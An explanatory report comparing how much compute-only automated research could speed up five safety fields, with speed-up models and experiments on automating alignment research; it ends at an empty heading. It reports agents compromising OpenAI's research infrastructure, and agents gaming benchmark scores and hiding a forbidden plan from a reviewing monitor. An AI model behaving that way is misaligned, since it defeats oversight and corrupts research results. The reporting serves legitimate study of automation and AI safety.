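# Which Safety Research Fields Gain Most from Automated Research That Needs Only Computers

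## What automated research is and which fields are compared

Automated research is research in which AI systems carry out steps that scientists would otherwise carry out themselves. At the low end, a scientist asks a chatbot for hypotheses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the far end, where teams of artificial researchers carry out every part of a project. Work near that end depends on agents, which are AI models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or a search engine. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) explains that an agent can inspect files, run commands and create or change documents on the user's behalf, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions.

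How much an agent speeds up a project depends on what the project involves. An agent writing a mathematical proof in a formal language can submit a draft to a proof checker, a program that verifies each step, often learn within seconds whether the draft holds, and try again. If the agent wants to know whether a drug stops a virus from infecting human cells, it can design the experiment in minutes, but a person or a robot then has to grow the cells. Dario Amodei notes in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that culturing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks, with no obvious way to hurry it. Animal experiments can take months, and experiments on people often take years.

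Safety research, or work to prevent serious harm from AI, cyberattacks or disease, includes projects of both kinds. If agents greatly speed up some projects but hardly speed up others, the order in which protective and dangerous technologies arrive may change. According to Chan and colleagues, one of the main open questions about automation is whether it will speed up defensive capabilities more than offensive ones.

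### The research cycle

Researchers choose a question, form a hypothesis, run an experiment, check the result and put it to use. They usually repeat these five steps many times in one project.

Other schemes divide the work into more steps. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop on automating AI research, borrows six categories from a small interview study: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing results, communicating and studying other people's work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted its own researchers' use of agents into six phases taken from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Both schemes describe AI research, and both end roughly when colleagues learn of the findings. Safety research needs the further step of putting a result to use, because a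 finding protects nobody until someone acts on it, for example when a company installs a patch, a hospital gives a vaccine or a developer changes how it trains its next model.

A physical step is a research or deployment step in which someone must handle matter or let a natural process run, such as growing cells or replacing equipment. Choosing a question and forming a hypothesis don't involve physical steps, though they may depend on data that only physical work can supply. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where clever physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Physical steps usually begin with the experiment. Checking the results also requires them if researchers need to repeat a measurement on fresh samples.

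Physical work can also be needed at the end of a project that was digital until then. A security researcher can find a flaw in the software of an industrial pump and write the repair without leaving the desk. If the pump's controller is too old to accept the update, a technician still has to drive out and replace it. The research in that case was compute-only, which means that every step of it, including the experiments, ran on computers, but the deployment was not.

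Compute-only research can stall for non-physical reasons. Amodei counts communication with people, and even existing software infrastructure, among the slow parts of the outside world. OpenAI faced such a delay in July 2026, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service that it used for training and later restored it under heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models that it meant to deploy. The company had decided that continuing was unsafe, and that decision was a bottleneck, a step that holds back the whole project however fast the other steps become.

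### What agents can do in late 2026

By late 2026 agents do much of the daily work of AI research, mainly the steps between choosing a question and judging the results. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August agents in its research organization ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor, though this measures running time and not how much they got done. OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looked at where performance remains uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would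 take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems down to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, and OpenAI's researchers still choose the questions, set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

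OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents, so the rise since March is not a clean measure of ability. These rates are also a poor guide to other fields, because AI research at an AI company is close to the best case for an agent. The experiments run on computers. Toner and colleagues add that the staff know their own models well enough to pick tasks that suit them, and that the company builds and tests new models partly with this work in mind. A hospital laboratory that buys access to the same model does not have these last two advantages.

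### The five fields

Automated theorem proving produces mathematical proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that a proof checker can verify them. Its value for safety is mostly indirect. Guarantees about encryption, software or learning systems depend on mathematics, and machine-checked proofs make unnoticed errors in that mathematics less likely.

Formal verification applies the same methods to programs. A researcher writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and then proves that the program meets it for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some. Researchers use it to rule out whole classes of bugs in software that lives or secrets depend on, and some hope to prove properties of AI systems in the same way.

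Interpretability is the study of which patterns inside a neural network stand for which concepts, and which computations lead to a given output. A model might behave well in tests only because it has recognized them as tests. Interpretability researchers want to be able to detect this by examining the model's internals, because its answers alone would not reveal it.

Cybersecurity researchers look for and repair flaws in software and networks, and work out how to detect intruders. They aim to prevent theft and sabotage, including attacks on hospitals and power grids and the theft of AI models. The same discovery can help attackers as well as defenders. Chan and colleagues give AI systems that identify software vulnerabilities as an example of a capability that could help both.

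Wet-lab biosecurity is laboratory research on protection against dangerous pathogens, whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. Researchers in a wet lab work with living cells, chemicals and other physical samples to develop and test vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. Other biosecurity work can be done on a computer, such as writing software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The comparison includes wet-lab biosecurity because it is the only one of the five fields whose central experiments cannot run on a computer.

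### Physical steps, computing power and automatic checks

Research that needs only computers can still be expensive, and a program can't always check its answers.

Research that needs only computers can still be limited by computing power. Training a large AI model involves no physical step once the data center is built, but it can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. An interpretability researcher studying a model of that size needs a lot of hardware just to run it. An experiment on a dish of cells needs almost no computing power but still takes days. OpenAI says that compute limits its research and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. This makes sense, because agents that propose experiments ten times as fast all wait for the same chips. The company's researchers seem to think the agents are worth a lot of hardware. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes,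 the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep them.

An automatic check is a test of a result that a program can run without human judgment. The standard example is a proof checker, which may take seconds to verify a proof that took an enormous search to find. Much research that needs only computers has no comparable check. For example, an agent could run a hundred experiments on a language model overnight and write up an account of how the model does arithmetic. A program could test parts of that account, for instance by switching off the components that supposedly do the arithmetic and seeing whether the model then fails at it. But experts may disagree about whether the account is complete or would help anyone notice a dangerous model. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research for this reason. Safety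 is harder to measure, especially when a model tries to hide its misbehavior.

Wet labs can use automatic checks too. Once the cells have grown, an instrument can count the survivors and a program can compare the count with a threshold, without human judgment. The agent can use the result directly, but gets it only after several days.

An agent works best when it can try something and immediately learn whether it worked, and has the resources to try again. A field with no physical steps may meet all or only some of these conditions.

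### Where the question came from

The idea of judging a plan by how much physical experimentation it needs is older than today's AI agents. In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It argued that the world should not expect a clear signal that the time to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, had come. Readers then argued online about how fast such a system could change anything, and one asked how much of science is thinking and how much is running experiments in the real world.

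People at MIRI were already using a version of that question to compare strategies for getting through the dangerous period around AGI's arrival. They asked how much physical experimentation a strategy required, how fast the experiments could run, how many could run at once, and how hard the equipment would be to build and operate. They expected AGI to have large advantages in speed, and experiments take up a larger share of the total time as thinking gets faster. The reader who had asked was not sure that the waiting times were fixed, and mentioned the "lab on a chip", a miniature device that already speeds up some experiments.

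Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, approached the question through economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots helps little when it has run out of planes. He proposed asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. He called this the "marginal returns to intelligence" and used it to reject two views he found equally implausible: that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days, and that it would add very little because data and social factors already limit progress.

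His list of what limits those returns is broader than MIRI's criterion. The first limit is the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and hardware. He adds that experiments often have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. The other limits are missing data, systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. The longer list matters for comparing the five fields because a field with few physical steps can still be limited in other ways. Interpretability has almost no physical steps, but neural networks are very complex. Cybersecurity has few, but somebody has to persuade the owners of old machines to update them.

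Amodei also expects intelligence to loosen many of the limits over time, for example through new methods that let scientists learn from cells in a dish what they used to learn from live animals. He pictures AI in biology as a "virtual biologist" that directs whole projects, through lab robots or by telling people which experiments to run. He thinks biologists could then discover their most powerful tools at least ten times as fast. As evidence, he notes that a small number of researchers make such discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. The discoveries also often come late. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

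The CRISPR case suggests that a shortage of good ideas delayed biology by many years, but it is weaker evidence about what happens once good ideas are plentiful. Much of the delay that Amodei describes came before anyone ran the decisive experiments, and an agent could plausibly remove that delay. The experiments would still take as long as the cells take to grow, at least until someone invents a faster method, and testing that method would also require a wet lab.

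## How the slowest steps limit a field's speed-up

If an AI agent plans a cell experiment in a minute instead of a week, but the cells then take three months to grow, the project is only about 7% shorter. A field's speed-up, meaning its rate of progress with AI divided by its rate without it, therefore depends heavily on the steps that AI leaves unchanged. Engineers and economists have each worked out formulas for how much those steps limit the speed-up.

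### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers met this problem when they began to link many processors together. Some parts of a program can run on all the processors at once. Other parts have to run in order, and extra processors don't help with those. Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of the whole program:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the fraction of the original time spent on the steps that speed up, k is how many times faster they become, and S is the overall speed-up. The term 1 − f is the fraction spent on the other steps, which take as long as before.

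The formula also applies to research projects. Suppose a vaccine team spends 40% of its time waiting on physical processes and AI speeds up everything else, so that f is 0.6. If the other steps become ten times as fast, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its original time, a speed-up of about 2.2. If they become a hundred times as fast, the speed-up is only about 2.46. Even if they took no time at all, the project would run only 2.5 times as fast, because the team would still have to wait on the physical processes. The first tenfold improvement brings almost all of the benefit, so a far more capable AI would add little.

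The limit, 1/(1 − f), rises steeply as the share of time spent waiting shrinks. It is 5 when waiting takes 20% of a project's time, 10 when it takes 10% and 100 when it takes 1%. In a project that agents have almost fully automated, removing one small slow step can speed up the work more than any improvement to the agents.

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of slow work is fixed, which is often wrong in research. Agents might plan so well that the vaccine team needs half as many rounds of experiments. Waiting would then take up 20% of the original time, and the limit would rise from 2.5 to 5. The law also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the team already writes its analysis software while the cells grow, faster programming won't finish the project any sooner.

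### Jones's model of research

Amdahl's law leaves out money, which matters because a team that saves on one task can spend more on another. The economist Benjamin Jones accounts for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), which puts Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence in mathematical form. He treats research as a large set of tasks, each done by people or machines, and calculates how fast a team can progress on a fixed budget. The machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI.

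The answer depends on the task share γ, which is the fraction of research tasks that machines can perform, and on M, their average productivity at those tasks. It also depends on a bottleneck parameter, θ, which sets how badly one weak task holds back the rest. If r stands for the output at each task, then

progress is proportional to (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The value of θ determines the type of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so high output at one task can make up for low output at another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest values. Suppose two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1. If the output of one grows without limit, so does the ordinary average, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2. Jones points out that Amdahl's law is a case of θ = −1, because a computer's speed is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts.

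His main evidence that research behaves similarly is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. That study looked at differences between the people on a project, whereas the new model is about machines. Jones argues that the same principles apply, which is reasonable, but the study didn't test this.

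He also notes that computers overtook people at some research tasks long ago, and by enormous margins. A matrix calculation that would take Jones a lifetime by hand takes his computer a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one part of drug design vastly more productive without speeding up the whole process very much. These cases are good evidence for bottlenecks in general, but we can't use them to determine whether θ in a particular field is −1 or, say, −0.5. Those two values imply very different speed-ups when AI takes over many tasks.

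#### Worked examples

Suppose θ is −1 and machines take one third of research spending, which is roughly the share that doesn't go to labor in official statistics. Now let the machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already perform. If s is their share of spending, progress rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)² = 1 / (2/3)² = 2.25

So infinitely good machines would a little more than double the rate of progress.

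This 2.25-fold gain is the product of two factors of 1.5. The first again follows from Amdahl's law. When a team has divided its budget as well as possible, the machine tasks, which take one third of the spending, also account for one third of the total delay (the sum of 1/r over all tasks). Infinite productivity on those tasks removes that third, so progress rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5. The second factor comes from the money the team no longer spends on machine tasks. It can now spend its whole budget on the human tasks instead of two thirds of it, so it can hire 1.5 times as many people, and progress rises by another factor of 1.5.

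The limit of 2.25 is probably too high, because it assumes that AI performs all of the machine tasks, and infinitely productive software wouldn't make telescopes and buildings infinitely productive too. Jones finds that if AI performs only half of these tasks, the limit falls to 1.44.

The limit rises a great deal once AI also takes over tasks from people. If h is the fraction of today's human tasks that people keep, the limit becomes 1/(h × 2/3)². The table gives this limit for several cases. The last column leaves out the gain from moving money.

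| Human tasks that AI takes over | Share of original spending on the tasks that remain | Limit on progress in Jones's model | Limit if moving money doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 1/2 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 1/3 | 9 times | 3 times |
| 90% | 1/15 | 225 times | 15 times |

However intelligent AI is, it has to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks to bring a tenfold speed-up. As it takes over more, the productivity it needs falls quickly. Jones calculates that if people start with half of all research tasks and AI takes over 60% of those, machines need to become about 100 times as productive for that speed-up. If AI takes over 80%, about 10 times is enough. Becoming competent at many more tasks is therefore usually better than becoming brilliant at the tasks AI already does. Jones expects fields that consist almost entirely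 of thinking, such as pure mathematics, to gain enormously and fields with a lot of experimentation, such as drug development, to gain modestly.

All these numbers are for the initial jump in progress. Later gains will be smaller if discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

### Steps that money cannot shorten

Jones measures progress per dollar, and in his model a team can always usefully spend spare money on whatever holds it back. But more money doesn't shorten some physical steps. A laboratory with twice the money can buy a second incubator and grow twice as many dishes of cells, but each dish takes just as long. A trial to test whether a vaccine still protects people after a year will take at least a year on any budget.

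For steps like these, moving money no longer helps, and only Amdahl's law applies. If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, the speed-up is limited to 15 times instead of 225, as the last two columns of the table show. This comparison treats shares of spending as shares of time, which is only roughly true. A team that wants a tenfold speed-up can leave about 32% of the original work untouched if it can pay to speed up the rest, but only 10% if it can't.

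Most laboratory work falls between these extremes, because money buys more experiments at once. A team with a large budget can test a thousand antibodies together instead of ten. It can also test several possible follow-ups before it knows which one it will need. Testing follow-ups early helps much less when there are too many to try them all, and running experiments in parallel doesn't make any single experiment shorter.

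### Computing power as a bottleneck

Research that needs only computers avoids these waits, but its experiments still need chips. Companies can buy chips, but not always as quickly or in the quantity they want. Whether this limits progress depends on how well researchers can make up for missing compute with more thought, for example by designing one good experiment instead of running ten careless ones.

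Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company can produce a lot with plenty of one and little of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one eventually does almost nothing unless the other grows too. At σ = 0, a company needs them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Jones's parameter θ is related to σ by σ = 1/(1 − θ), so his θ of −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5.

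#### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then used two methods to check how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages, and got opposite answers.

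In the baseline model, the input is the amount of computation. Its price fell sharply, and companies bought so much more of it that people's share of spending went down. Companies behave this way when compute can replace people, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

The other model counts experiments close in size to the largest current AI models. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, even as computation got cheaper, because the AI models grew so much. Yet people's share of spending fell. The companies kept paying for large experiments when people would have been relatively cheaper, which suggests that people couldn't replace them. Here the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

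The disagreement is mostly about whether AI researchers need experiments near the size of the best models or can learn what they need from small ones. The data can't settle this, partly because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

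Both later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a very different split from one third. The paper proposes a better test, in which a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, the paper suggests using AI labor in place of human labor, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

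#### How low is the ceiling?

If researchers and compute are complements, a fixed stock of chips limits how fast AI research can go. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculated this limit by assuming that labor and compute matter equally today. With the substitution parameter θ at −1, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would only double the pace. They would make it 4 times as fast at −0.5 and 32 times as fast at −0.2. Davidson had heard that estimates from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed-up between about 2 and about 100 times.

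Davidson thinks these estimates make compute look like more of a bottleneck than it is, and that the true value of θ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Economists usually estimate θ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, and in which the number of workers increased rather than their intelligence. AI researchers can also run the same experiment on a smaller scale, which has no equivalent in a factory that makes washing machines. As AI algorithms become more efficient, researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. And the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments of that size that the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If progress depended on that number, it should have slowed down.

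This last argument seems to be the best reason to doubt the estimate near zero, because it uses the history of AI itself. But it doesn't show that compute hardly matters, since researchers had far more total compute by the end of the decade, and medium-sized experiments may have been good enough until now.

A reader's comment below Davidson's essay raises a more basic problem with these ceilings. In a world with today's chips but only one slow AI researcher, Bob, the same formula would imply that billions of superintelligences could make AI progress only a few times as fast as Bob does. Today's companies are already much faster than that. The ceiling therefore depends on whether labor or compute is scarcer at the start, and nobody has good evidence that the two are in balance now.

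#### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much research labor. The copies would run on additional chips, and compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

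Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting in a queue for compute. Forethought summarizes their answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times, which is very little for 900 times the labor. The individual estimates vary even more than that:

| Researcher | Normal time for some amount of AI progress, and time with 900 times the labor | Speed-up | Gain in the experimental work from using smaller experiments where possible |
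|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2 years; 30 years in 10 years | 1.5 times; 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times | More than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 years; 10 years in 3 or 4 years | 10 times; about 3 times | Very large |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 year; 10 years in 1 or 2 years | 3 times; 5 to 10 times | 15% to 20% |

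Researcher 3 expected a tenfold gain from smaller experiments and gave the highest overall estimate, while Researcher 1 expected a 5% gain and gave the lowest. These experts disagreed about how much smaller experiments can help, which is also what separates Whitfill and Wu's two models. One interviewee explained that small experiments can mislead because some methods work only at large scale. For example, training on human feedback might not improve very early language models even though it improves later ones.

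The interviews can't establish the right speed-up, because the interviewers found the five people through their own networks and the answers cover almost the whole disputed range. In Davidson's formula, 900 times the labor with the same compute gives a speed-up of about 2 at θ = −1 and about 10 at θ = −0.2. Still, none of the five expected a speed-up close to 900, even in a field with no physical steps and with every employee replaced.

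In an interview, one researcher also considered fields that need data from the physical world, such as robotics, where collecting data would be extremely slow compared with the available thinking. The researcher advised using the extra thinking to get physical feedback faster, for instance by designing laboratories very different from today's.

#### Evidence from inside AI companies

By November 2026 there was some evidence from Anthropic, where AI does much of the work. According to AP (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

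METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this share is too high. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor if compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. Once he accounts for compute growth, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

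Agents also use chips. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that the share of its research compute going to such agents had grown a hundredfold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). Chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time. If a company hands over more tasks without buying chips or making its agents more efficient, each task gets less compute. In 80% of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the agents' efficiency was a tighter constraint than the range of tasks AI could do. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so we can't use it to tell whether agents' or experiments' demand for chips matters more.

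The compute used in a final training run is a poor guide to how much compute research needs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. The company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders had typically guessed. But researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which also use compute, and Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

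### Uneven task shares inside one company

To apply any of these formulas to a field, someone has to estimate how much of the work AI can do. In principle this means listing every task, weighting each by the time it takes and testing AI on all of them. Jones suggests starting from benchmarks such as PaperBench, which splits the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 small tasks. In 2025 the best AI system completed 21% of them. That figure is out of date, and replicating a paper doesn't include deciding what is worth studying. Researchers have since sorted Anthropic's model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time, but Tadepalli notes that they published only totals.

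The 46% average success rate for OpenAI's agents can mislead, because the rate is 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for code that serves finished models. Assume, generously, that each success saves all the human time and each failure adds no work. By Amdahl's law, a project made up only of monitoring could then run up to 4.8 times as fast, and a project made up only of serving code up to 1.3 times as fast.

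A project that splits its time equally between monitoring and serving code has a speed-up limit of 2.1, well below 3, the midpoint of the two tasks' separate limits. The limit would rise to only about 2.7 if agents became perfect at monitoring, but to about 9.5 if they became perfect at serving code instead. Most of the possible speed-up comes from improving the task agents do worst, so a field with a high average success rate can still move slowly. OpenAI warns that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress will probably not keep up with its measures of activity.

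This unevenness can also make a speed-up temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can help to improve. Progress is quick at first. But as that algorithm improves, it uses a smaller share of the system's total computation, until the other algorithm uses almost all of it and the rapid progress ends.

They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run more efficiently. Writing code to serve models is closely related, and one can test whether the code runs and how fast. Yet OpenAI's agents had their lowest reported success rate on this work. When results are easy to check, an agent can find out that it has failed, but it still has to be able to write code that passes the test.

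## Whether results can be checked without human judgment

Even if agents can do all the work in a field, it gains little unless someone can quickly tell which of their results are right. Suppose a researcher takes nine days to produce a correct finding and a colleague takes one day to check it. If agents produce findings almost instantly and every finding is correct, the team gets one a day instead of one every ten days, a speed-up of 10. If only one in five is correct, the colleague needs five days of checking to get one good finding, and the speed-up falls to 2. The colleague may also approve some wrong findings, which later projects will then build on.

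### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success that experts reliably agree on. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) takes this distinction from the AI researcher Jan Leike and treats it as a spectrum. Many research tasks fall in between. For example, when an agent tests a model for bad behavior, running the test is crisp, but deciding which behavior to look for is fuzzy.

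Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. People can't easily write down what makes something a picture of a bus, but they recognize one at once. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and they think research contains many of them. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, and physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

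The best experiments on automating crisp and fuzzy work come from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Alignment research needs only computers, like most of the five fields compared here, though it isn't one of them. Researchers have tried to automate it both with and without an automatic score.

### Alignment research with a score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents a problem with a single number to raise. The agents had to train a strong model using only the answers of a much weaker one. This mimics a future in which people supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The number was

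performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task about which chatbot answers people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

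The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from tuning to the test. Results on new data are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, while the second-best scored 0.75 on math but worsened performance on code. One of the agents' leading methods produced no clear gain when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model.

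The agents also gamed the score. On the math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher. On the coding problems, agents ran the code to see if it worked instead of learning to judge it. Some worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries but had not predicted the tricks. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

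#### Ten measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behavior and took more precautions against gaming. The behaviors include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), unsupported claims, power seeking and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Public benchmarks can already measure many such failures.

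For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving. Each of the five repeated this cycle:

1. The agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper.
2. A monitoring model read the agent's code. It rejected the method if the code used benchmark data or a stronger model's answers, or differed from the description.
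3. The agent used the method to train a small model, of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

The program used three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each one it measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

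It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so an agent couldn't win by mastering a single benchmark. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also appeared in nearly all tests with Petri, an auditing tool that converses with a model to try to provoke bad behavior. Using several benchmarks mattered because the improvement did not generalize when agents optimized for only one.

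#### The comparison with human researchers

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team implemented. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. That average is lower because it includes three failures on which no valid human idea scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours.

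An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the chips for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200.

The agents could revise their ideas repeatedly after seeing results, which the researchers could not do. The agents' score is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so some of it is luck. For these reasons Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

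In another, fairer test, they compared 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups could revise their methods, and they did about equally well, so human guidance about where to start added little on these problems.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In other attempts, agents built training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. None of these attempts became the method the team reported for any failure. The monitor can't establish how much cheating it missed, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to hide it.

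An early trial tested the same method on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the trained model scored 65% on Petri, close to the released version's 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for Petri in this trial, so the result is weaker evidence than a score on a hidden test.

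*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports good results from an automated search using benchmark scores, so the finding doesn't depend on one team. In both cases, people had already decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. Each test of a remedy would then also take days, and the agents could no longer try hundreds of methods.

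### Research without a score

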